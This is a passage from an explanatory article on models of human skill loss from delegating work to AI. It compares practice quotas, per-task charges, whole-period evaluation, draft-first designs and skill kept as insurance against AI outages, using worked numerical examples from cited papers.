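| 25 | 15.625 | 13.125 | 15 |
| 30 | 20 | 14.375 | 20 |

At k = 20, the two rules lose the same amount. The best share is one half, but the quota holds her at a quarter, while the charge lets her go up to three quarters. Above k = 20, the charge does better because a good enough AI is worth paying for. The charge's shortfall never exceeds about 1.4 for k above 15, whereas the quota's keeps growing as the AI improves. Since AI systems do keep improving, a quota needs regular revision, more so than a charge.

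### Judging whole periods

The analyst could also compare periods instead of individual reports. She would pick a share to delegate, keep it for a year, and record the average value of all her reports. Then she would try a slightly different share and keep whichever did better. She doesn't need to know k to do this. If k is 30, each larger share does better than the last, so she gradually moves to total delegation.

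A short period misses most of the loss of skill. The table shows where she stops at k = 15 if skill adjusts at Caosun and Aral's rate of 0.3 per year and she always makes small changes from a settled share.

| Length of period | Share and lasting value if she compares whole periods | Share and lasting value if she compares only their final days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.73, 8.3 | 0.71, 8.5 |
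| 1 year | 0.68, 8.8 | 0.62, 9.3 |
| 5 years | 0.51, 10.0 | 0.36, 10.5 |
| 10 years | 0.41, 10.4 | 0.27, 10.6 |

Even three-month periods are much better than delegating everything, which gives her 5, because she can see from the total that the hardest reports aren't worth delegating. But to count most of the skill loss, she needs periods of several years, and nobody can run many of those in a career. If k rises by a point a year, her results improve whatever she does, and she may credit her latest change. A firm could get around this by having similar analysts delegate different shares of their work at the same time.

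The rule also can't get her out of total delegation when a delegated report is always worth 7, because reducing delegation in small steps makes every period worse.

Caosun and Aral propose a whole-period rule for managers that ties part of a manager's bonus or promotion to how the skills of the people she supervised develop over several years, much as companies pay executives in shares that vest later. In the running example, lowering the manager's discount rate from 0.33 to the worker's 0.10 would reduce the share delegated from 0.51 to 0.375. They also recommend regular tests without AI, since output alone can't show whether skill is falling. They derive the effect of longer horizons from their model and haven't tried it on managers.

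### Changing how people use AI

Caosun and Aral also suggest changing how the work is done. A law associate could draft her own analysis before she sees the AI's version. A diagnostic system could show its reasoning instead of a single recommendation, so that an experienced doctor can catch errors in it. Caosun and Aral expect such designs to make the result depend more on the user's skill (a higher β) and, in most cases, to somewhat reduce what the AI contributes on its own.

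A higher β alone could make things worse for a meliorator. Suppose drafting first lowers k from 15 to 12 and raises β from 1 to 1.5. An analyst who compares averages still delegates everything, and she now gets 2 per report instead of 5, because a high β doesn't help someone with no skill left. Drafting first helps if it also keeps her in practice. If it preserves half her skill, total delegation gives her 9.5. Caosun and Aral's equations don't include this benefit, because skill in their model depends only on the share delegated. Requiring the draft seems more important than making the AI's output depend on it.

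They also suggest letting people learn a job properly before they get AI for it. This matters most where there is a tipping point, and a temporary measure can be enough there. The analyst whose delegated reports are always worth 7 prefers her own work below a share of 0.3. A charge of a little over 7 would get her out of total delegation, and her employer could drop it once she was safely below 0.3. In the running example, however, she would drift back to total delegation as soon as the charge ended.

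Huang and Vishnoi propose three ways to move that boundary. One is to subtract an amount from the value of each delegated task when the learner compares the options. With Δ = 2 and an AI skill of 0.8, the tipping share is 11%. Subtracting 0.21 makes the learner respond as if the AI's skill were 0.5, which raises the tipping share to 33%. Another is a penalty when a teacher detects AI work. If teachers detect half of it, the same formula gives a tipping share of 21%.

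Under the remaining proposal, conservative reliance updates, learners reduce their reliance on the AI faster when their own work beats the AI's. This doesn't help a learner who never catches up with the AI. The proposal differs from reacting more slowly to all evidence, which can backfire for people who are better than the AI.

Huang and Vishnoi derived and plotted these effects but did not test them on people. In their model, none of the three keeps a mixed allocation, but each makes the learner more likely to end up delegating nothing.

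### Skill as insurance

Forced practice wastes output when total delegation is best. Caosun and Aral give data entry and templated letters as examples of work that may as well go entirely to AI. At k = 30, the practice quota of a quarter reduces the analyst's earnings by 5.625 per report, or 28% of what she could have, and the work she has to do by hand may be dull.

The usual reply is that AI can fail or disappear, and then somebody has to do the work. Liu and colleagues created a small version of this in their trials, which found that AI help lowers later unaided performance. In the first trial, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), they removed the assistant without warning before the last three fraction problems. People who had used it also gave up more readily than those who had worked alone.

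Retained skill therefore has some value as insurance, but that doesn't justify keeping it no matter what she gives up. A(x) already includes her ability to catch the AI's mistakes, so adding that ability as insurance would count it twice. W(x) does leave out the work she must do with no AI at all.

Suppose, at k = 30, that AI is unavailable for a fraction q of her reports, and that these matter v times as much as the others. Her total is then

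(1 − q)W(x) + qvS(x).

If a report written during an outage matters as much as any other (v = 1), limiting delegation to a quarter of her reports beats total delegation only when AI is unavailable for more than 43% of them. If AI is unavailable for 1% of them (q = 1%), the best policy is to write about one report in 200 by hand for practice. At that failure rate, the quota beats total delegation only if a report during an outage matters at least about 74 times as much as an ordinary one. That ratio is absurd for a monthly summary but quite possible for the work of a reactor operator or a pilot. With q at 1% and v at 100, she should delegate only about half her work.

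Paying one analyst in 20 to stay in practice, or keeping a contract with another AI supplier, may be a cheaper way for a firm to insure against losing access to its AI. One practiced analyst can cover for a single colleague who loses access, but not for the whole office.

*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* measures the value of retained skill in another way, through novel tasks that AI can hardly do. A skilled person gets 100 for such a task and the AI gets 1. With the paper's other numbers, and as many training tasks as repeated ones, a low-skilled worker does better to do her training tasks by hand if more than about 2.4% of her tasks are novel, and to delegate them if fewer are. The threshold would be higher if the AI could do some of the novel tasks too.
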